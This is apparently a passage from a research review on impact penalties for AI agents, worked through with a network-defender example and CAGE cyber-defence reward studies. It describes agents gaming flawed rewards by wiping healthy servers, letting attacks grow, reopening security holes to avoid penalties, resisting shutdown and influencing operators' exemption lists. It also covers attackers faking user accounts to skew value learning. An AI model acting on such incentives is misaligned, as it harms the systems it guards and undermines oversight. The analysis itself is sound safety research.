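The defender could also learn what people want by watching them, which the 2021 version of *Be Considerate* suggests as one way to obtain the value functions. An attacker who knew this could create nine false accounts that behaved as if they wanted the archive gone. If the defender weighted the ten apparent users equally, the bonus would favour deletion by nine to one. *Be Considerate* also describes a cautious version that uses only the value function of the worst-off user. A single false account would disable this version, because the lowest value would be 0 whether or not the archive survived.

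Vika Krakovna thought that agents might learn much of the necessary structure from how people have arranged the world, and that designers could build that structure into the weights of the deviation measure. Common patterns in how people arrange things may well show that they value archives, but are less likely to show whether this particular deletion is permitted. On AXRP, Daniel Filan asked how a measure that didn't draw on what people care about could ignore an agent's accidental effects on next year's weather but count a hurricane the agent deliberately sent towards a city. Krakovna answered that an impact measure probably can't be both independent of human values and useful.

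Operators can supply the missing information through permissions, for example by requiring a signed order for every deletion. The defender then only has to check whether the order is valid, not judge anyone's character. This protects the archive from an attacker without a signature, but not from one who has stolen the officer's key.

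## How much defence a penalty permits

Even a defender that knows a deletion is illegitimate may not stop it if the penalty for doing so is too large. In the archive example, with the stepwise baseline and absolute differences, blocking the attack incurs a single penalty of β/3, and the defender blocks whenever its task reward is larger than that. The penalty is 0.2 when the weight β is 0.6, and 10 when β is 30. Designers need a weight low enough to allow the rescues they want and high enough to deter the damage they don't want.

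### One weight for every attack

Suppose the defender protects a network of 1,000 servers, and each server whose condition differs from the stepwise baseline adds 1 to the deviation. The operators give a reward of 1 for stopping an attack of any size. Because of a flaw in the task reward, the defender could also gain 0.5 by wiping ten healthy servers that slow down its other work.

| Plan | Reward | Servers changed | Worthwhile at weights below |
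|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an attack on one server | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wipe ten healthy servers | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Stop an attack on 100 servers | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |

At penalty weights between 0.05 and 1, the defender stops the small attack and spares the healthy servers, but it lets an attacker take 100 servers. It stops that larger attack only at weights below 0.01, where it also wipes the healthy servers. A suitable weight exists only if every defence the operators want earns more reward per server changed than any harm does. When the reward is fixed, a large defence earns very little per server.

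Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty's weight loosely reflects how wrong the designer thinks the task reward might be. The designer of a defending agent may be certain that the agent should stop attacks and much less certain about the rest of the reward, but a single weight covers both.

Armstrong and Levinstein's bound on the task reward means that the penalty weight, β, limits how many servers the defender will change. If its total reward can't exceed 1, the defender never accepts a penalty above 1, so it never changes more than 1/β servers. At a weight of 0.01, the limit is 100 servers, whether the defender is saving them or wiping them.

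### Paying more for a larger defence

The operators could instead set a reward of 1 for each server saved. Stopping the large attack then earns 100 and is worthwhile at any weight below 1, so every weight between 0.05 and 1 gives the right result for all three plans.

The larger reward can also pay for more damage along the way. Suppose the only way to save some servers is to destroy others that the attacker would have left alone and that the task reward doesn't cover. Each saved server brings the defender 1 − β, and each destroyed one costs it β, so it accepts up to

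(1 − β)/β

destroyed servers for each one it saves. That is nine at a weight of 0.1 and one at a weight of 0.5. At 0.9 the defender must save nine servers for each one it destroys, but it then gains only 0.1 per rescue, and a little effort could make the rescue unprofitable.

Truncated differences avoid this conflict because they don't penalise the rescue itself. The operators can therefore raise the weight to 10, at which the defender must save ten servers for each one it destroys. But truncation still ignores damage to things the attacker would have destroyed anyway and lets the defender resist shutdown, as earlier sections described.

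Rewarding a defender for each server it rescues also gives it a reason to let an attack grow. If an attacker threatens ten servers today and will threaten 100 tomorrow, a defender with a weight of 0.5 gains 5 by stopping the attack now and 50 by waiting. A reward for each running server at each step removes this incentive but, as with the archive, it can also outweigh severe damage. Saving 100 servers for 1,000 steps is worth 100,000, while wiping 900 of a customer's servers incurs a single penalty of 900 at a weight of 1. A reward that grows with the attack therefore works best when the defender has no very destructive way to stop it.

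### Lowering the weight step by step

Designers who don't know the right weight could start with one so high that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein thought this unsafe. The designers might lower the weight a million times without any effect, and the next step might take the agent past the safe range into dangerous behaviour. There might not even be a safe range, because news that the AI had done anything at all could affect economic policy or later AI research, and the AI might foresee this.

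Turner and colleagues were more hopeful, because side effects appeared in their crate environment only at small penalty weights. They concluded that it seemed a designer could lower the weight until the agent is effective. *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, a forum post about the study, presents the experiments as support for this procedure.

Turner later worked out when there is a safety margin. Suppose a reasonable plan is worth 0.3 to the agent and has an impact of 1, while a catastrophe is worth at most 1 and has an impact of at least 10. The reasonable plan becomes attractive at penalty weights below 0.3, but the catastrophe only at weights below 0.1. The designers could therefore lower the weight to a third of the value at which the reasonable plan becomes attractive before risking the catastrophe.

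A defender penalised for absolute differences has no such margin, because stopping an attack on 100 servers counts as the same impact as destroying 100 servers. If the defence is worth 0.3 and the destruction could be worth 1, the destruction becomes attractive first as the penalty weight falls. The three plans in the table follow a similar pattern. As an operator lowers the weight from above 1, the defender starts to stop small attacks, then to wipe healthy servers, and only later to stop a large attack. An operator who tested on small attacks and stopped at the first success would see neither of the last two changes.

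### Consequences that should be exempt

Designers could keep the penalty's weight high and exempt the results they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, explored this using the example of an AI told to cure cancer. After a cure, people will notice that they are well, hospitals will lose income and the population will grow, and nobody wants the AI to prevent any of this. But an AI penalised for changing the death rate might kill enough people to keep the rate the same.

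The same can happen when an AI removes a danger. Suppose its task makes it less likely that some other, hostile AI will destroy the world. If this enormous change incurs a penalty, the AI has a reason to choose a plan that will probably fail. It could also succeed and then create new sources of hostile AI to restore the danger to its previous level.

For a network defender, the danger might be a security hole that gives an attacker a 30% chance of breaking in. The defender earns a single reward for closing it. With the inaction baseline and absolute differences in probability, the defender then incurs a penalty of 0.3β at every step, because the network is safer than it would have been if the defender had done nothing. It can escape this penalty by opening another hole that gives the attacker the same chance. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, as it did for the archive.

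Yudkowsky doubted that designers could exempt everything that follows from completing the task. An AI told to paint cars pink might use self-replicating nanomachines, and their spread would follow from the painting. Similarly, a defender might stop an attack with a patch that copies itself onto every machine it can reach, including those of strangers. The exemption should cover the safe archive but not the spreading patch.

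One way to draw this line is to exempt only the effects that most ways of doing the task would cause. A defender could then still be penalized for damaging the archive or installing software on strangers' machines, since most ways of stopping an attack do neither. But Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI shutting down a nuclear power plant should release as little radiation as it can, not just a typical amount. Similarly, if most ways of stopping an attack take the network down for an hour, this exemption gives the defender no reason to make the outage shorter.

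Separating good consequences from bad ones may therefore require human values. As a fallback, Yudkowsky suggested giving the AI a short list of permitted consequences for each task and having it ask its operators about other large effects. For the archive, the list might contain only "the archive is intact" and "the attacker is disconnected". The AI would then have a reason to influence what its operators put on the list.

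In a discussion of the proposal, one objector thought it was more promising for an AI to learn which changes people consider important. If 1% of big changes are important, the AI can at least treat every big change as having a 1% chance of being important. Yudkowsky worried that this would produce too many questions. If ten people each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, they check 440 items and will miss a catastrophe that the AI ranks 1,000th. A defender's operators would have even less time if the attack were going to succeed within minutes.

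### Deliberate loopholes

Armstrong and Levinstein thought that designers can describe the good they want much better than all the harm they fear. They therefore proposed specific loopholes that would let a low-impact AI have one large effect.

The simplest loophole exempts a message from the penalty. The penalty compares the world where the AI is on with the world where it is off, but only among cases in which the same message was sent. So that such cases exist, a separate device sends a random message if the AI is off. An AI defender could use its message to send firewall rules. The penalty would still discourage it from influencing the world in any other way, but would not discourage it from sending harmful rules.

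Another loophole depends on an announcement of success. In one example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and its owners later announce whether that stock did best. Without the AI, they would pick a stock at random and be right one time in a thousand. The penalty compares the world where the AI's advice succeeded with the world where a random pick happened to succeed. The owners get rich in both worlds, so the penalty doesn't count that as a difference, but it would count a takeover of the stock exchange.

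If the archive's operators announce each evening that it is intact, the baseline becomes a world without the defender in which the archive survived anyway. The defender is then penalised for deleting the archive after the announcement, but not for saving it. This baseline resembles the one from a routine defence, except that nobody has to write the routine. It is suitable only if attacks fail fairly often without the defender. If one attack in twenty fails because the attacker makes a mistake, the baseline is an ordinary world. If an attack fails only when the whole city loses power, the baseline is a city without power, and the penalty gives the defender a reason to cut power to the actual city. For this reason, Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the chance of success without the AI not to be too low.

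"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" also describes how two AIs, Alice and Bob, could deflect an asteroid with a laser. Alice supplies the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Each is designed to consider only cases in which the other is off. In those cases the laser will miss, so supplying a single coordinate has almost no effect. Both AIs therefore give the correct coordinate, and the laser hits. The scheme fails if the AIs can see each other working. It is therefore poorly suited to network defence, where two defenders would soon notice each other's changes, but it could work for a response prepared in advance against a fixed target.

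### Can a neutral penalty be useful?

Rohin Shah, first author on the toy-train experiments, expected a conflict between keeping a penalty independent of human values, having it rule out every catastrophe, and leaving the AI able to do useful work. Shah gave a deliberately silly example in which the task is worth at most 1 and any action incurs a penalty of 2, so the agent never acts. That penalty still meets nearly all of the requirements Turner had listed for an impact measure.

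Shah also argued that what counts as a catastrophe depends on values. If people had cared enough about staying better than machines at board games, it would have been a catastrophe when the program AlphaGo beat the best human Go players. Turner replied that a low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, for instance by switching it off. He argued that real catastrophes, unlike losing at Go, destroy people's ability to pursue many different goals. He added that nobody had yet named a goal that an AUP agent could not pursue in some low-impact way, since the penalty only rules out certain methods.

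Shah was not convinced, and in a later exchange expected AUP to block most interesting plans along with the catastrophic ones. Shah thought that if designers loosened AUP enough to allow the interesting plans, it would allow catastrophic ones too.

Defending 100 servers is a difficult case for Turner's reply. If the penalty uses absolute differences and the attacker wipes all the servers in the baseline, every method of saving them counts as changing 100 servers, so no low-impact method exists. Truncated differences allow one, but they also remove the penalty on gaining power. Designers can avoid both problems only by specifying which gains are acceptable.

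### A world that changes quickly

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked what "low impact" would mean for the work people most need AI to do. Christiano wanted AI to help people design and enforce agreements about dangerous technology, negotiate with each other and manage the effects of AI itself. Christiano thought the likely failure was that the world would change faster and faster until people lost control of it over months or years. The terrible outcomes need not then involve more impact than the intended ones. Christiano thought low impact would matter mainly if everyone had agreed not to transform the world with AI and feared doing so by accident.

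Enforcing an agreement is a kind of defence, so a penalty based on absolute differences is larger for stopping a serious secret breach of a treaty than for stopping a minor one.

A penalty permits defence against gradual change more easily than against sudden change. Suppose the defender again receives a reward of 1 for each attack it stops, with a penalty weight of 0.5 per server. If an attacker targets one server a day for 100 days, the defender gains a net 0.5 each day by stopping the attack. If the attacker targets all 100 servers at once, stopping that single attack would bring a reward of 1 and a penalty of 50, so the defender does nothing.

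Turner replied to Christiano that low-impact agents could slow the world down, because each could change it only slightly. A good measure would also keep the joint effect of many agents within the sum of their allowances. A hundred defenders with an allowance of one server each could then stop the sudden attack together, while a single faulty defender could wrongly wipe only one server. But if they all had the same fault, they could wipe 100. Turner also hoped that low-impact AI could answer technical questions about alignment, but acknowledged that using the answers would not be low impact.

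### Restore charges in network defence

Researchers in automated network defence already train agents against attackers, and have to assign numbers to both damage and repair. They don't use relative reachability or AUP. Many use the CAGE Challenges, a series of simulated networks in which a "blue" agent defends against a scripted "red" attacker.

In the second challenge, blue can restore a computer to a known good state. As *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) explains, this removes the attacker but disrupts the computer. *SoK* (2026), a paper on pitfalls in reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, lists the rewards:

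| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Attacker holds a user computer | −0.1 |
| Attacker holds an enterprise computer | −1 |
| Attacker holds the operational server | −1 |
| Attacker holds another operational computer | −0.1 |
| Attacker successfully disrupts the operational server | −10 |
| Defender restores a computer | −1 |

If the penalties for computers the attacker holds apply at every step, ten clean steps offset the penalty for restoring a user computer, and one does so for an enterprise computer. Preventing a single disruption of the operational server offsets the penalty for ten restores. These calculations leave out the attacker's chance to spread, which makes early repair more valuable.

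The rewards resemble a starting-state baseline with truncated differences, because the defender loses points for a compromised computer, no matter who compromised it, and repairing the computer stops the loss. Unlike that baseline, the rewards don't penalise ordinary changes to the network, such as a user editing a file, because the designers listed which changes to penalise. The defender therefore has no reason to interfere with ordinary changes.

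*CAGE Challenge 4*, from the defence research partnership TTCP, changes the penalties during the mission. In Operational Zone A, the defenders normally lose 1 point when a user cannot work and 1 when the attacker disrupts a machine, but they lose 10 in each case while that zone's mission is active. They lose the same number of points whether the attacker has broken a user's machine or a defender is restoring it. A restore takes five steps, so the defenders could lose up to 5 points for lost work at quiet times and up to 50 during the mission. The penalties for harm from an attack and harm from the defence both rise when the zone matters more, which would not happen with a single fixed weight.

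Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the simulator deducts a further 1 point per restore, which the challenge's published reward tables leave out. This deduction accounts for 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the benchmark's two standard defenders, and for 40.3 of the 50.89 points that separate KEEP from the other, H-MARL. The simulator deducts the point even when it ignores the restore command because the agent is still busy with something else.

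To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues added a supervisor that could see every compromised machine and order restores. It either sent its orders at once or held them until the agent was free. These are the average changes per episode:

| Defender and timing | Benefit before restore charges | Extra restore charges | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, at once | 24.0 | 36.9 | −12.8 |
| KEEP, held | 37.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
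| H-MARL, at once | 21.7 | 46.0 | −24.3 |
| H-MARL, held | 28.7 | 25.4 | 3.3 |

The restores helped in all four cases, but the charges outweighed the benefit when the supervisor sent its orders immediately. The gain of 3.3 is too small to distinguish from zero. A flat charge matters much more for defence against a mild attack than against a severe one. Against a harsher attacker, which made the defenders lose about six times as many points, holding the orders improved KEEP's score by 172.7 points compared with sending them immediately, and only 11.8 of those points came from lower charges.

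Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested whether defenders need a restore charge at all. In a faster version of the second CAGE network, they compared the standard rewards with a much simpler one. It pays 1 point per step if the attacker has been kept to the user computers, where it starts, and has compromised nothing else. The averages below are for episodes of 100 steps:

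| Attacker's successes | Standard rewards | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Privileged access to the operational server | 8.12 | 0.33 |
| Privileged access to enterprise computers | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Privileged access to user computers | 4.20 | 20.64 |

Agents with the simple reward also restored computers less often, although their reward did not penalise restoring. Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards can produce restraint without an explicit penalty. The result is less clear for an operator with one vital system to protect, because the standard rewards led to fewer disruptions of the operational server. In the worst 5% of cases, agents with the standard rewards also averaged 2.02 compromised computers, compared with 3.11 for those with the simple reward.

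The restraint also did not carry over to every setting. In Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator, agents that earned a point whenever no computer was compromised restored a computer at all 100 steps if the attacker moved first. Agents with a penalty of 0.5 per restore did so about 81 times. When the defender moved first and could place decoys, agents without the penalty restored less than once per episode, and those with it about 41 times. Whether an agent holds back seems to depend on what else it can do as well as on the penalty.

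### Rules for deployed models

Developers of language models mostly state such limits in words. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 contains a few hard constraints, which no instruction or benefit can override. They limit Claude's own actions and don't require it to prevent the same acts by others. For example, Claude must never help with a biological attack, but the constraint doesn't require it to do whatever it can to stop one.

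Refusing to act always satisfies the hard constraints, just as standing by never incurs a penalty under the stepwise inaction baseline. But unlike a side-effect penalty, the constraints don't measure change, so saving the archive doesn't breach them merely because it changes the future. Nor can a large enough reward justify an exception. A defender that launched a seriously damaging cyberattack on somebody else could breach them however many archives it saved.

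Under the constitution, Claude should weigh costs and benefits outside the hard constraints and take special responsibility for harm it causes itself. The constitution distinguishes this from intervening against harms that nobody has asked Claude to address, which Claude's role should limit. A model that operators have assigned to guard an archive is therefore in a different position from one that notices an attack while editing a spreadsheet. In the side-effect formulas, only the task reward reflects that difference.

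OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025 version) tells the assistant to avoid side effects the user has not authorized, to check before causing serious ones, and to prefer steps that are easy to reverse, such as backing up a folder before changing it. This guidance too is closest to the stepwise baseline, because it concerns what the assistant's own actions cause. The preference for backups also resembles relative reachability with a starting-state baseline, since a backup keeps the earlier state reachable.

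A penalty based only on the number of things changed ignores whether the changes were authorized. If the operators have allowed the defender to disconnect servers during an attack, disconnecting a hundred of them may be acceptable, while deleting one unrelated file without permission is not. The penalty would still rank disconnecting the servers as worse.
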